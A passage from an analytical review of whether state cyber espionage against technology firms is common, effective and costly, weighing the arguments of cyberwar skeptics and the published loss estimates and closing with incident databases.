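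This is strong evidence for the skeptics' case about coercion, but it is almost irrelevant to whether espionage works. Suppose a government copies the plans for a jet engine and its engineers use them to save five years of research. The operation would count as producing no concession, because the victim hasn't changed its behavior and may not even know about the theft.

Their definition of espionage has the same slant. They define it as an effort to change the balance of information "in a way that enables coercion". That describes stealing a rival's negotiating position or war plans fairly well, but it poorly describes stealing a drug formula to manufacture the drug. Their data cover major operations with some impact on foreign policy, so they could easily exclude a quiet theft from a company if it never became a diplomatic issue.

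The victims' responses are more informative. Of the 148 espionage operations, 107 (72 percent) met with no cyber response from the victim within a year. The share was 66 percent for disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic, and 51 percent for what the paper calls degradation, meaning attacks that damage or destroy something on a network. Some victims of espionage won't have noticed it in time, and others may have replied with sanctions or criminal charges, which these figures don't include, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that governments are untroubled by being spied on.

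When victims did respond, their responses were often fairly strong. Valeriano and Jensen scored each response for severity on a ten-point scale, and 35 scored four or more. According to their appendix, 22 of those 35 followed espionage. They attribute 25 of the 35 to the United States retaliating against repeated Russian and Chinese operations. So victims usually did not respond to spying, but the American government in particular sometimes thought it serious enough to retaliate.

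Where the paper discusses how difficult espionage is, it mostly proposes ways to make it harder. Valeriano and Jensen wanted the United States to strengthen its defenses and share more intelligence with industry. They also recommended planting false data that intruders would find irresistible, so that spies would lose confidence in what they had stolen. They had reason to think the defenses needed work, because a government audit had found that Defense Department testers, using relatively simple tools, could take control of weapons systems under development and operate largely undetected.

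The paper hardly mentions technology firms. It says Russian hackers infiltrated Westinghouse, which builds nuclear power plants, among many other targets during a dispute over sanctions. It also mentions a 2015 agreement between the United States and China to limit what it calls cyber-enabled economic warfare. The agreement shows that both governments considered theft from companies important enough to negotiate over, but Valeriano and Jensen use it only as an example of diplomacy that kept a rivalry under control.

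### The texts side by side

Rid, Gartzke, and Valeriano and Jensen all compared espionage with war, and espionage looks fairly good in that comparison. Rid thought it replaced some violence, Gartzke that it might make wars less likely, and Valeriano and Jensen that it was safer than a policy of preemptive strikes. A company whose designs have been stolen and stored on a foreign server has no reason to find this reassuring, because it was never choosing between theft and war.

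The table shows each author's position on the four questions about theft. "Not assessed" means that the author neither accepted nor rejected the claim. Lindsay's 2015 brief is included for comparison because it is the only text that deals mainly with whether stolen industrial data is useful.

| Text | Does it happen? | How hard is it? | Does it pay the thief? | Are the published losses right? | How much on technology firms? |
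|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rid's 2012 article, pp. 20–22 | Yes, most political incidents | Easier than complex sabotage | Not assessed | Not assessed | A little: MI5's warning and the F-35 |
| Rid's 2013 book and talk | Yes, and growing | Easier than before, but only a few states can do the best work | Full success still takes human sources and context | Accepts that financial damage is possible | A little: calls taking companies' data the major problem |
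| Gartzke, pp. 70–71 | Yes, though victims may be unsure | Safer than sending agents, but leaves traces | Uncertain, because secrets are hard to interpret and use | Repeats one industry figure without testing it | Almost nothing |
| Valeriano and Jensen | Yes, over half of known operations | Better defenses and false data would make it harder | Rarely wins concessions; commercial gain not assessed | Not assessed | Almost nothing: two passing mentions |
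| Lindsay's 2015 brief | Yes, "strong evidence" | Bureaucracy and information overload hamper Chinese operators | Doubtful, especially for advanced products | Thinks the feared loss of competitiveness is overstated | A lot, mainly on manufacturing |

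## The case that theft is the main strategic danger

The cyberwar skeptics thought spying was common but didn't expect it to change which countries are powerful. Other scholars and many American officials thought it might. They argued that while people debated whether hackers could black out a city, foreign governments were steadily copying the technology that makes a country rich and strong.

Someone who holds this view can accept nearly everything the skeptics wrote about war. Gartzke argued that cyberattacks achieve little because engineers soon repair the damage. Engineers cannot undo a theft in the same way, because the thief keeps the copy. If lasting effects are what matter, Gartzke's own reasoning is a reason to look harder at theft.

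### How small thefts could add up

Harknett and Smeets (2020), in *Cyber Campaigns and Strategic Outcomes*, asked whether Gartzke's thesis might be "both correct and misplaced". They agreed that hacking is a poor way to coerce anyone. But a state can gain on a rival without coercing or fighting it, and they thought the cyberwar debate had mostly ignored this.

They define an operation as a set of coordinated actions against a computer or network, such as breaking into a contractor's system and copying its files. A campaign is a series of operations that together produce a strategic advantage, meaning a shift in the distribution of power toward whoever runs it. For example, a state might steal parts of a missile defense design from contractors in several countries. No single theft would matter much, but together they might save the state years of development or show it how to get past the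 defense.

China is their main example. They found few, if any, public reports of the Chinese government using hacking to disrupt or destroy foreign targets, but a database that researchers had compiled from security companies' reports listed 79 hacking groups operating from China, although not all necessarily worked for the state. Anyone looking only for cyberwar might overlook these groups and call China the most peaceful cyber power. Valeriano and Jensen's count of political concessions has the same limitation.

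Harknett and Smeets also explain why a state might prefer many small operations to one big attack. The victim may not notice a slow loss, and even if it does, it is unlikely to go to war over any single theft, so having the stronger military is of little use. Gartzke had called cyberwar a weapon of the strong, but by this argument theft could suit a country that is still catching up.

Theft can harm the victim even if the thief never copies the product. A state that learns how a fighter aircraft works may be able to design defenses against it. The victim may also have to spend time and money limiting the damage, as Lockheed Martin did when it rewrote software and redesigned antennas for the F-35.

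### Cyber persistence theory

In 2022 Harknett developed the argument further with Michael Fischerkeller and Emily Goldman in the book *Cyber Persistence Theory*. They start by observing that computer networks connect every state to every other, so rivals are in constant contact. Software and equipment also keep changing, which closes old weaknesses and opens new ones, so no defense or method of breaking in stays effective for long.

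They conclude that a state which waits for an attack and then responds will keep losing ground, and that it is safer to look for weaknesses all the time, fixing its own and exploiting its rivals'. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which keep a state safe by deterring attacks. In their theory, the typical cyber operation is a fait accompli, in which a state takes what it wants before the victim notices or can respond. Copying a company's designs fits this description well. The thief makes no demands, and so does not face the problem Gartzke identified for anonymous attackers who want concessions.

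In 2018, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense organization, adopted a strategy based on the same ideas, called "persistent engagement." It meant confronting foreign hackers continuously, including on networks outside the United States. Valeriano and Jensen warned against this kind of policy a year later.

The theory plausibly explains why states hack each other constantly, but constant hacking wouldn't necessarily change the balance of power. If two rivals steal from each other at about the same rate, both might work hard and end up roughly where they started.

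### Has anyone measured the effect?

Skeptics reply that the accumulation is more asserted than measured. Joshua Rovner, a scholar of intelligence, describes competition in cyberspace as an intelligence contest with new technology. Gartzke and Lindsay likewise think hacking mainly expands the scope of spying and covert operations, which have rarely decided much by themselves.

Harknett and Smeets answer with the historian Michael Warner's argument that covert operations used to have only marginal effects, but computers let states run so many that these effects could add up to something strategic. They write that the record already shows a difference in kind, but they don't estimate how much power has shifted. Elsewhere they are more cautious, writing that campaigns "could potentially" become an important alternative to war and that states may fail to get the advantage they want.

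Their discussion of stealth aircraft shows why it is hard to measure how much power theft shifts. They quote the defense analyst Robert Farley, who thought China was about twenty years behind the United States in stealth technology but ahead of everyone else. Farley attributed China's position to legal access to foreign technology, theft and heavy state investment. To isolate the effect of theft, we would need to know how far China would have got with legal access and state investment alone.

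The value of the thefts can't simply be added up, either. Five stolen copies of the same radar design are worth no more than one, while stealing one missing document might make four other stolen files usable. Harknett and Smeets also allow one campaign to include different hacking groups, different kinds of victims and fairly loose coordination, so almost any set of Chinese break-ins could be called a campaign after the fact.

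Those who see theft as the main strategic danger are right that looking for war and coercion is a bad way to detect gains from theft. This is a gap in the skeptics' case, but it doesn't show whether the gains are large.

### The officials' version

American officials were much less cautious. In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, who ran both the NSA and Cyber Command, told an audience in Washington that cyberattacks were causing "the greatest transfer of wealth in history".

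In *Chinese Cyber Espionage*, testimony to a congressional commission, Mulvenon (2013) gave a practical reason to expect more such theft. China had once run an agent inside the American aerospace industry. The operation required case officers, secret communications, payments and travel, and it ended in an embarrassing public trial. Hackers might take the same volume of files in one evening. Joel Brenner, a former US counterintelligence chief who later criticized Lindsay for underrating the Chinese threat, asked why anyone would run a spy if they could steal the information remotely.

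Some officials contrasted theft with cyberwar. Mike McConnell, a former director of national intelligence, said Chinese hackers wanted information, such as the characteristics of a weapons system, and were not trying to destroy data. In *Responding to Chinese Espionage*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis called the spying a new kind of conflict that did damage without armed force.

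But the warnings about theft and about destructive attacks often came from the same people. McConnell had also written that cyberattacks could be as devastating to the American way of life as a nuclear weapon. In May 2013 Alexander told a Reuters conference that destructive attacks on the United States would get worse, and that theft of intellectual property would too if the country did nothing, according to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance industry publication. Someone who doubted the first prediction would understandably doubt the second.

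### Where Alexander's numbers came from

In the 2012 speech, Alexander credited the security company Symantec with an estimate that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year. He also cited an estimate by McAfee, another security company, that cybercrime cost the world $1 trillion. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), reporters for ProPublica, tried to trace both numbers.

The citations for the $250 billion figure lead in a circle. Symantec had taken the figure from elsewhere, and its footnote cited a legal paper that didn't contain it. One of the psychologists who had worked on Symantec's report said the footnote should have named a different paper, which cited a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it hadn't developed the number and pointed to a Justice Department document that credited the US Trade Representative. The Trade Representative's office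 said it hadn't developed the number either and pointed to a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce, which had credited the FBI.

McAfee's $1 trillion estimate at least had a known origin. A marketing company surveyed about 1,000 executives around the world, whose companies had lost an average of $4.6 million worth of intellectual property in 2008. McAfee staff multiplied that average by the number of similar companies in the countries studied. To reach $1 trillion, they must have counted more than 200,000 companies.

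The number appeared in a press release but not in the study itself. Eugene Spafford, one of the Purdue University researchers who analyzed the survey, said he was "kind of appalled" by it. President Obama nevertheless used it in a 2009 speech.

Rid told Maass and Rajagopalan that Symantec did outstanding work analyzing threats, but that such companies had a vested interest in portraying the environment as more dangerous. So at least one cyberwar skeptic questioned the industry's claims about danger, although he wasn't denying that the break-ins happened.

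Even the word "transfer" is doubtful, because it implies that the thief gains what the victim loses, and these figures estimate only the victims' losses. In the blog post *Study Shows Cybertheft Really Isn’t the Greatest Transfer of Wealth in History*, emptywheel asks whether cyber theft could be a bigger transfer than colonization or slavery. The post reports a later study that put losses at $25 billion to $100 billion, although this range seems to cover only the United States, while McAfee's $1 trillion estimate covered the whole world.

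### What one answer can do to a survey

In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained why multiplying a survey average is risky. A small minority of victims suffers most of the losses, so the average depends on a few people whose answers nobody checks.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost to online crime, and use the answers to estimate losses in a population of 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people. Nineteen of them report losing $500 each, one reports losing $50,000, and the rest report nothing. The reported losses add up to $59,500. Multiplying by 200,000 gives an estimated national loss of $11.9 billion, of which $10 billion comes from one person's answer.

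Suppose this person typed an extra zero and really lost $5,000. The estimate should have been $2.9 billion. The other victims' mistakes can't cancel this one out. Even if all nineteen had wrongly reported losing nothing, the total would fall by only $9,500, but there is no limit to how much someone can exaggerate.

In a 2006 Federal Trade Commission survey on identity theft, researchers threw out two answers from a sample of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of losses, roughly tripling it. One respondent had tried to report a $999,999 "theft of intellectual property" as identity theft.

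Surveys can also underestimate losses. Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with American household wealth. The richest 0.01 percent of households hold about 11 percent of the wealth, but a random sample of 1,000 households has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Similarly, if a handful of companies lose most of the valuable trade secrets, a survey could easily miss them all.

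They mostly examined consumer surveys about identity theft and fraudulent emails, so they didn't show that a few extreme answers dominated McAfee's survey of executives. But the $4.6 million average doesn't rule this out. Most of the companies could have lost a few million dollars, or a few could have reported enormous losses while the rest lost almost nothing.

Using a model instead of a survey doesn't solve the problem if the model's inputs are unknown. *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity* (Schneier, 2018) describes a RAND model whose estimates of the direct worldwide cost of cybercrime range from $275 billion to $6.6 trillion, depending on the assumptions.

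### The IP Commission's estimates

The most influential estimate came from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China. The IP Commission (2013) put annual American losses at over $300 billion, roughly the value of US exports to Asia, though it called the exact figure "unknowable". It also endorsed Alexander's phrase. The members based their estimate on other studies and on what experts told them. They warned that the surveys behind some of those studies were flawed, but used them because they had nothing better.

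One of those studies suggests a much lower total. The US International Trade Commission estimated that infringement in China cost American firms $48.2 billion in 2009, within a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion. The IP Commission thought China accounted for 50 to 80 percent of worldwide losses, which would put the total at about $60 billion to $96 billion. Even the top of the trade agency's range, combined with the lowest share for China, gives only $181 billion. The IP Commission argued that such studies tend to understate the losses. That may be true, but we can't work out from this how much to add.

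The IP Commission (2017) gave a range of $225 billion to $600 billion, and this time showed how it got there:

| What the estimate includes | How the Commission calculated it | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | 20% of the value of the fakes, on the assumption that this share replaced genuine sales | $29 billion | $41 billion |
| Pirated software | 0.1% of US GDP | $18 billion | $18 billion |
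| Stolen trade secrets | 1% to 3% of US GDP | $180 billion | $540 billion |
| Total | | $227 billion | $599 billion |

Fake handbags and unlicensed copies of software have little to do with foreign spies stealing designs. Theft of trade secrets is much closer to the subject, and it makes up 79 percent of the low total and 90 percent of the high one. Both totals therefore depend mostly on the claim that this theft costs 1 to 3 percent of GDP.

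That claim came from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and CREATe, a nonprofit that helps companies protect their secrets. CREATe's president attached the study to her Senate testimony in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft* (Passman, 2014). The researchers worked from estimates for other things that are hard to measure, including seven kinds of illicit activity, rather than adding up thefts. They reasoned that trade secret theft was probably of a similar size, and wrote that most of their measures fell between 1 and 3 percent of GDP.

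Of the seven illicit activities, only drug trafficking (1.4 percent), black markets (2.5 percent) and corruption (2.9 percent) fell between 1 and 3 percent of GDP. Tax evasion, fraud by employees and illegal flows of money out of poor countries were all higher. Software piracy, probably the most similar to trade secret theft, was only 0.1 percent. If the Commission had used that percentage for trade secrets, it would have estimated $18 billion instead of $180 billion to $540 billion.

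There is no good reason to pick software piracy either. Tax evasion and trade secret theft are both hard to observe, but this doesn't make them the same size. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, criticizes the method for not starting from actual cases. It quotes the economist Stephen Roach, who called the step from these comparisons to 1 to 3 percent of GDP "a rather large leap of faith".

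Counting court cases gives a much lower figure. According to *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, American courts awarded about $100 million a year in trade secret cases, and only five cases exceeded $100 million. The court total is far too low as an estimate of all theft, because many victims never discover their losses and few can sue a foreign government. But the Commission's high estimate for trade secrets is 5,400 times larger, and documented thefts account for hardly any of the difference.

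### How much of this is hacking?

None of the 2017 total comes from counting thefts by hackers. The Commission didn't divide its trade secret figure between hacking, dishonest employees and other methods, or between governments and private thieves. In 2013 it had written that citizens and businesses acting on their own initiative were behind much of the cyber theft originating in China. It also cited a study of 621 successful breaches in 2012, in which hackers with links to a state were responsible for 19 percent. That is a share of incidents, so it can't be used to work out what share of the losses states caused.

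In 2015 William Evanina, a senior US counterintelligence official, said that economic espionage through hacking cost the United States $400 billion a year. The IP Commission reported that it had found no evidence against this figure, but its own low estimate for trade secrets stolen by every method was $180 billion, less than half as much. After leaving office, Alexander also gave a figure of $400 billion, but for Chinese theft of intellectual property, according to Fox Business' *Chinese theft of US intellectual property ‘greatest transfer of wealth’ in history*.

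A more careful estimate appeared in July 2025, when the British government published Alma Economics' *Economic Impact of Intellectual Property and Knowledge Assets Theft from Cyber Attacks*. The researchers matched a database of known cyberattacks with the accounts of about 3,600 British firms from 2014 to 2023, then compared the sales and profits of firms that had suffered an attack with those of other firms.

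Among small and medium-sized firms, sales growth in the year of an attack was 16 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Across all firms the drop was 2 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Firms tended to recover the following year. Alma Economics used these results and earlier research to estimate that cyber theft of intellectual property and similar assets cost the British economy between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024, or 0.04 to 0.30 percent of GDP. The same percentages of American GDP in 2015 would be about $7 billion to $54 billion, far below Evanina's $400 billion.

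This estimate has serious weaknesses too. The database didn't show which attacks had succeeded or what the attackers had taken, so the researchers used malicious data breaches as a substitute, and these can include thefts of customers' personal information. The estimate covers criminals as well as states. It also leaves out firms with incomplete accounts, which might include some that the theft ruined. And a year or two of sales figures won't show the damage if a foreign competitor needs ten years to turn stolen designs into a product. But the researchers started with attacks on real companies, and they explained what they didn't know.

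Critics of the large loss estimates mostly accepted that the theft was real. Nick Akerman, a lawyer who contributed to McAfee's study, told Maass and Rajagopalan that the problem was enormous but he didn't see how anyone could put a dollar figure on it. A skeptic who wants to show that states rarely steal technology would have to dispute the known cases, rather than only point out McAfee's faulty multiplication.

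Doubts about the dollar figures don't settle Harknett and Smeets' argument either, because a theft's effect on power can differ from its value in money. The plans for a radar might sell for little but be very useful to an air force that expects to face it. Still, if the totals are unreliable, officials can't use them to show that theft is the main strategic danger. They would need evidence of what the thieves took and what they managed to do with it.

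## Which reasons for doubt apply to theft

Suppose a hacker working for a foreign government has broken into the network of a company that designs computer chips. The hacker could disable the company's servers for a week, and the foreign government could threaten to do it again unless the company's own government lifts a ban on exporting advanced chips. Or the hacker could leave the servers running and copy the designs. Both plans start with the same break-in, so a reason for doubt that applies to only one of them must concern what happens afterwards.

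### One break-in, two uses

Rid denied that cyberattacks were war partly because they hurt nobody, but theft does not require violence. The lack of violence may even help the thief, because a government is less likely to respond with force to a quiet theft than to an explosion.

Anonymity is a problem for the blackmailer because the victim has to know whom to obey. Anonymity also makes any deal hard to enforce. The company's government could lift the export ban, wait for engineers to find the hole in the network, and then restore the ban. Gartzke expected victims to break such promises, since the attacker can't show that it can still do harm. A thief doesn't need anyone to keep a promise, and Gartzke noted that anonymity helps "certain kinds of political theft" as well as espionage.

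Technology thieves may be easier to identify than other spies, however. In *Policy Roundtable*, a 2020 debate among Chesney, Smeets and colleagues about how to describe hacking between states, Lindsay wrote that finding the culprit is hard only if there are many suspects and the victim won't pay for an investigation. Few countries could do much with the design of an advanced chip. If one of them later sells a chip with a suspiciously similar layout, the list of suspects gets shorter, but the theft has already succeeded by then.

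The damage from an outage ends when engineers restore the servers, but a thief keeps the stolen copy, although it may lose its value. Chip designers replace their products every few years, so a thief who needs five years to manufacture a stolen design may end up with an obsolete chip. Gartzke's argument allows for lasting harm from theft. He wrote that hacking would remain a supplement to ordinary force unless someone found a way to use it to change the balance of power permanently, but he didn't consider whether stealing technology might do that.

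An attacker who makes threats also has to prove they are real. Gartzke contrasts this with Richard Nixon, who reportedly threatened to resume bombing Hanoi to speed up peace talks. Hanoi had recently been bombed and knew what to expect, so Nixon could make the threat without disclosing the bombers' flight plans. But if the hacker in the chip company gave a convincing demonstration, the engineers would learn where to look. A thief doesn't have to demonstrate anything and might use the same hole every night for a year. Each visit still risks discovery, which could end the thief's access, but the thief may have copied a great deal by then.

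Gartzke's point that an attacker needs an army to exploit a brief advantage applies to theft in a modified form. To use a stolen chip design, the thief needs engineers who understand it and a factory that can produce the chip, and very few factories can make the most advanced chips. So if cyberwar favors countries with strong militaries, theft should favor countries whose industry was already close to designing the chip itself.

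Gartzke's most general reason for doubt was that people who could do harm usually gain nothing from it. He notes in a footnote that aggression becomes endemic when harm has "an intrinsic payoff", as it does for vampires, which feed on people. A foreign government gains from shutting down a chip company's servers only if somebody then does what it wants, but it gains directly from copying the company's designs if it can use them. Gartzke's examples of sensible caution, locking the door at night and not handling large sums of cash in a dark alley, are largely precautions against thieves.

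### The two plans as arithmetic

Roughly, a government can expect coercion to be worth

(chance that the attack has its effect) × (chance that the target yields) × (gain) − (cost of retaliation)

and theft to be worth

(chance of exfiltration) × (share of the value absorbed) × (value) − (costs).

Exfiltration means copying data out of the victim's system. The costs of theft include running the operation and any punishment that follows.

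To see how these differ, suppose that ending the export ban would be worth $1 billion to the foreign government, and that the designs would also be worth $1 billion if its industry could make full use of them. The hacker has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at either job. Retaliation for the outage would cost $100 million, and the theft would cost $20 million.

| Plan | Chance that the hacking succeeds | What has to happen next | Prize | Cost | Expected result |
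|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion, if victims give in easily | 80% | 50% chance that the target yields | $1 billion | $100 million | Gain of $300 million |
| Coercion, if the skeptics are right | 80% | 5% chance that the target yields | $1 billion | $100 million | Loss of $60 million |
| Theft, with some absorption | 80% | Thief absorbs 20% of the value | $1 billion | $20 million | Gain of $140 million |
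| Theft, with almost no absorption | 80% | Thief absorbs 2% of the value | $1 billion | $20 million | Loss of $4 million |

The cyberwar literature mainly argues for replacing the first row with the second. Temporary damage, doubtful threats and unknown attackers are all reasons to expect that the target won't yield. With these numbers, coercion is profitable only if the chance of yielding is above 12.5 percent. But the expression for theft doesn't include that chance, so even if it fell to zero, the theft in the third row would still be worth $140 million. With the other numbers unchanged, the theft would be unprofitable only if the thief absorbed less than 2.5 percent of the value.

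In their Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen counted concessions in about 4 percent of cyber operations. Many of those operations were espionage and made no demand that a target could grant or refuse, so the figure isn't the success rate of attempted coercion.

Some of the skeptics' arguments do affect other terms. Rid and Lindsay both stressed how much tailoring Stuxnet needed, which makes an attack on unusual machinery less likely to work. This makes little difference to the chip company, because its servers are much more ordinary than Iranian centrifuges. Gartzke argued that strong countries can punish their attackers, which makes coercion riskier. The same threat could make theft riskier too, if the victim discovers it and the victim's government cares enough to respond.

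The calculation also makes coercion look better than it is, because it leaves out the cost of the attack. The two plans also interfere with each other, since disabling the servers would send engineers looking for the hacker, and a government that hadn't yet copied the designs might lose the chance. If this made it give up the theft in the third row, the loss from coercion in the second row would grow from $60 million to $200 million.

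Victims of hacking sometimes give in. In 2021 the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the US East Coast, paid about $4.4 million to a gang that had locked its computers. But the gang asked for very little compared with the cost of a long shutdown, made clear whom to pay, and offered a tool to unlock the files in return. A government demanding a change in another country's export policy is asking for much more. Many gangs now combine disruption with theft by copying a victim's files before locking them and threatening to publish the copies. The victim can't end that threat by restoring a backup, so the gang has a lasting hold that an outage alone would not give it.

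### Doubts that do carry over

A security test showing that the chip company's network is easy to enter would be evidence about the chance of exfiltration, but it wouldn't show that any government wants the designs or could use them. Gartzke notes that few of us have hardened our living rooms against cruise missiles, although a missile could certainly hit one. A company that tried to guard every file equally well would waste most of the money it spent on protection. People who warn about theft therefore need to explain who would want the information and why, as well as how someone could take it.

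Even a real break-in can leave the motive unclear. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, describes how the NSA entered the networks of Chinese military hackers to study their tools and improve American defenses. The Chinese would hardly have seen this as defensive. The hacker in the chip company could likewise be after the designs, preparing an outage, or looking for a route into a customer's network, so counting every break-in as a theft would exaggerate the number of thefts.

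The hacker might not work for a state either. Nina Kollars, a Naval War College professor who took part in Chesney and colleagues' debate, gives the example of an enormous attack on a French cloud computing provider in September 2016. Three American students carried it out to sabotage rival hosts of the video game Minecraft. The next month, other people reused their code in an attack that disrupted internet service on the East Coast.

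Buchanan also gives a reason to think spying costs governments more than it first appears to. In 2012 almost all of Syria lost internet access, reportedly because an NSA espionage operation went wrong. The hacker copying the chip company's files could likewise crash its servers by accident. The company would then notice the break-in, and its government might retaliate as if the outage had been deliberate. The example's $20 million cost figure would be too low if such accidents were common.

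Secrecy makes it hard to judge who is winning. Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, imagines seeing everything that two rival spy agencies had collected. We might be able to tell which had collected more and which had got into the harder targets, but we still might not know which was ahead, because an agency can have information without understanding it. The public sees much less, mostly headlines about individual break-ins, which Rovner warns may exaggerate one side's lead. A report that hackers took a huge amount of data from a chip company would sound alarming even if most of the data was old test results.

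Secrecy also hides thefts that succeeded. Buchanan's warning that "incomplete numbers lie" was aimed at Rovner, who had argued that the exposure of American hacking operations caused little lasting harm. So secrecy is a reason to distrust confident estimates in either direction. It makes exaggeration easier, but it doesn't show that any particular warning is exaggerated.

People who warn about theft may also benefit from the warning. An essay in Boston Review about cyberwar advised readers to look closely at well-defined dangers before giving government agencies the new powers they wanted. This is good advice about espionage too, since an agency can ask for a larger budget to stop spies as easily as to stop saboteurs. The chip company's interests are more mixed, because admitting to a theft might frighten its investors and customers, but blaming a foreign competitor's success on theft might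 help it get tariffs or subsidies. Such interests are a good reason to ask for better evidence, but they don't show that the warnings are wrong.

### Cyber conflict as an intelligence contest

Once many scholars had accepted that hacking was a poor way to fight a war, they had to decide how else to describe it. Rovner's answer in 2019 was that it is mostly an intelligence contest, in which rivals

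- race to collect information,
- race to exploit it,
- secretly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances,
- sabotage each other's capabilities, and
- put assets in place for spying in a future conflict.

Rovner's *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (2020) gave a shorter definition, in which states steal secrets and exploit them for relative advantage. Copying chip designs clearly fits this definition, and in 2019 Rovner had named intellectual property theft as China's main effort in foreign networks.

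Rovner thinks deterrence is mostly irrelevant in such a contest, because no combination of threats and promises will stop a rival's spies from collecting information. He makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, which take a great deal of time and money and would provoke such a ferocious response that threats of punishment are believable. If he is right, we should expect governments to keep copying each other's designs but not to black out each other's cities. Someone who extended doubts about cyberwar to espionage would wrongly predict that the copying would be rare too. But Rovner also thinks China has had mixed results in using stolen information to reduce its military disadvantages, and points out that taking intellectual property is much easier than reverse engineering it.

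A later article in War on the Rocks, the website that published Rovner's essay, accepted his idea but argued for separating espionage from covert action. It recommended resilience against espionage, and some kind of signal to the other government in response to covert action such as election meddling. A Carnegie Endowment paper on Russia's cyber operations recommended resilience against attacks on civilian infrastructure too, on the grounds that they were largely inevitable and recoverable products of an intelligence contest. Resilience is a less complete answer to theft than to an outage. Good backups would get the chip company working again after a week, but they wouldn't make the stolen designs secret again. The company would have to stop the files from leaving, or make a stolen copy less useful.

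The contributors to Chesney and colleagues' debate divided almost evenly over Rovner's idea. Michael Warner, the historian at US Cyber Command, criticized it because he thought the much larger scale of hacking made it different from ordinary spying. He also observed that China's theft of intellectual property was "hardly hidden", even if the individual thefts were stealthy. This is a problem for a theory built around secrecy, because the campaign can continue after everyone has heard about it, even though each theft may depend on deceiving a particular company.

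Fischerkeller and Harknett pointed out that Chinese hackers had targeted hundreds if not thousands of companies for American intellectual property. They also cited a United Nations panel's 2019 estimate that North Korea had raised $2 billion for its weapons programs, partly by stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The thefts worked without anyone having to yield to North Korea, and the money helped the country resist sanctions meant to make it yield.

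The example shows that theft can matter without coercion, but not how much stolen technology is worth. A thief can spend stolen money after laundering it, and so gets a large share of its value. Stolen chip designs, by contrast, require engineers and a factory before they can be used.

Lindsay defended the idea that cyber conflict is an intelligence contest. He agreed with Warner that the scale was new, but thought the activity was still spying. He also suspected that Cyber Command had institutional reasons to disagree. It grew out of the NSA, and a military organization that produces its own results can expect more money and independence than one that only supports others. He compared its new doctrine to the theory that bombing alone could win wars, which helped the US Air Force in its early years even though it often disappointed in practice. The accusation is plausible, but scholars' connections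 don't reliably predict their conclusions. Rovner, for example, had just spent a year at the NSA and Cyber Command when he published his essay describing cyber conflict as an intelligence contest.

*Deter, disrupt, or deceive* (Chesney and Smeets, 2023) continued the debate as a book. The outcome matters less for theft from companies than the participants suggest. Both sides expect states to keep stealing without starting a war, and neither thinks that the difficulty of coercion will stop them. They disagree about whether many small thefts add up to a shift in power. Choosing between the labels "intelligence" and "strategic competition" can't settle that, because the label doesn't change how useful a thousand copied chip designs are.

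### Deception as a defense

In their 2015 article *Weaving Tangled Webs*, Gartzke and Lindsay argue that people have mistaken the ease of deception on the internet for ease of attack. Their argument applies directly to theft. Hackers usually get in by deceiving someone, for example with an email that seems to come from a colleague, or by making harmful software look harmless. But hackers who depend on deception have to hold back to avoid exposing themselves, especially in a complicated network where it is easy to make a mistake. Defenders can also use deception.

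The chip company could put fake designs on its servers, in folders that no employee has any reason to open. Anyone who opened them would set off an alarm. If the hacker copied them without getting caught, the thieves might waste months on a chip that could never work. This defense is more useful against a thief than a saboteur, because someone who only wants to shut down the servers doesn't care whether the files on them are real.

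Defenders can use fake documents to help catch a thief, as an early case shows. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, was following an intruder who kept searching for military information. Stoll and his colleagues made up official-looking documents about missile defense. The intruder stayed connected long enough while reading them for investigators to trace the call to West Germany, where he belonged to a group that sold its findings to the KGB.

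In the expression for theft, decoys lower the chance of exfiltration if they help to catch the hacker, and they raise the costs if punishment follows. Even after a successful theft, they can lower the share of the value absorbed. A thief who suspects that some of the designs are false has to check all of them, and a small error in a chip design might be discovered only after a factory has made the chip. In his 2013 article, Gartzke similarly argued that a vault deters bank robbers less than dye packs and numbered bills, which stop them from enjoying the money.

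Decoys also have drawbacks for the company. Its engineers need to know which designs are real, so a hacker who reads their messages may find out, and an employee who sells secrets would already know. Many companies also won't make the effort. Gartzke and Lindsay showed that companies can use deception against spies, but they did not show that most companies do.

The effect on a determined state depends on how many targets it can choose from. Lindsay and Gartzke argued that deception is hard to scale up, because fooling each well-defended target takes a separate effort. Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that a state can go after many easier targets instead. That works for a government that wants a wide range of foreign technology and doesn't much mind where it comes from. But if a government wants the most advanced chip design, only two or three companies may have it, and those companies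 have the most reason to prepare for a thief.

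## How often states steal from technology firms

Nobody knows how often states steal from technology firms. Researchers have built several public databases of hacking by governments, and espionage makes up most of the incidents in those that use it as a category. But none of these databases has a separate count of stolen technology, and they include only break-ins that somebody noticed and made public. They are good evidence that state spying is common, but to see how much of it affects technology firms, we have to look at individual cases.

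### What the databases count

The 272 operations in the Cato Institute paper come from the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which Valeriano and Ryan Maness built. The dataset covers only states that are active rivals, leaves out criminals and other non-state hackers, and can count many separate attacks as one incident. Maness, Valeriano and colleagues describe a larger version, with 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. Of those incidents, 61 percent were espionage, 28 percent were disruption and 10.7 percent were more serious attacks that degraded a network.

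That makes about 264 cases of espionage, up from 148, so espionage accounts for roughly 116 of the 161 added incidents. The new version covers only four more years, but the team also rebuilt the older data, so some of the added spying may have happened before they published the smaller count.

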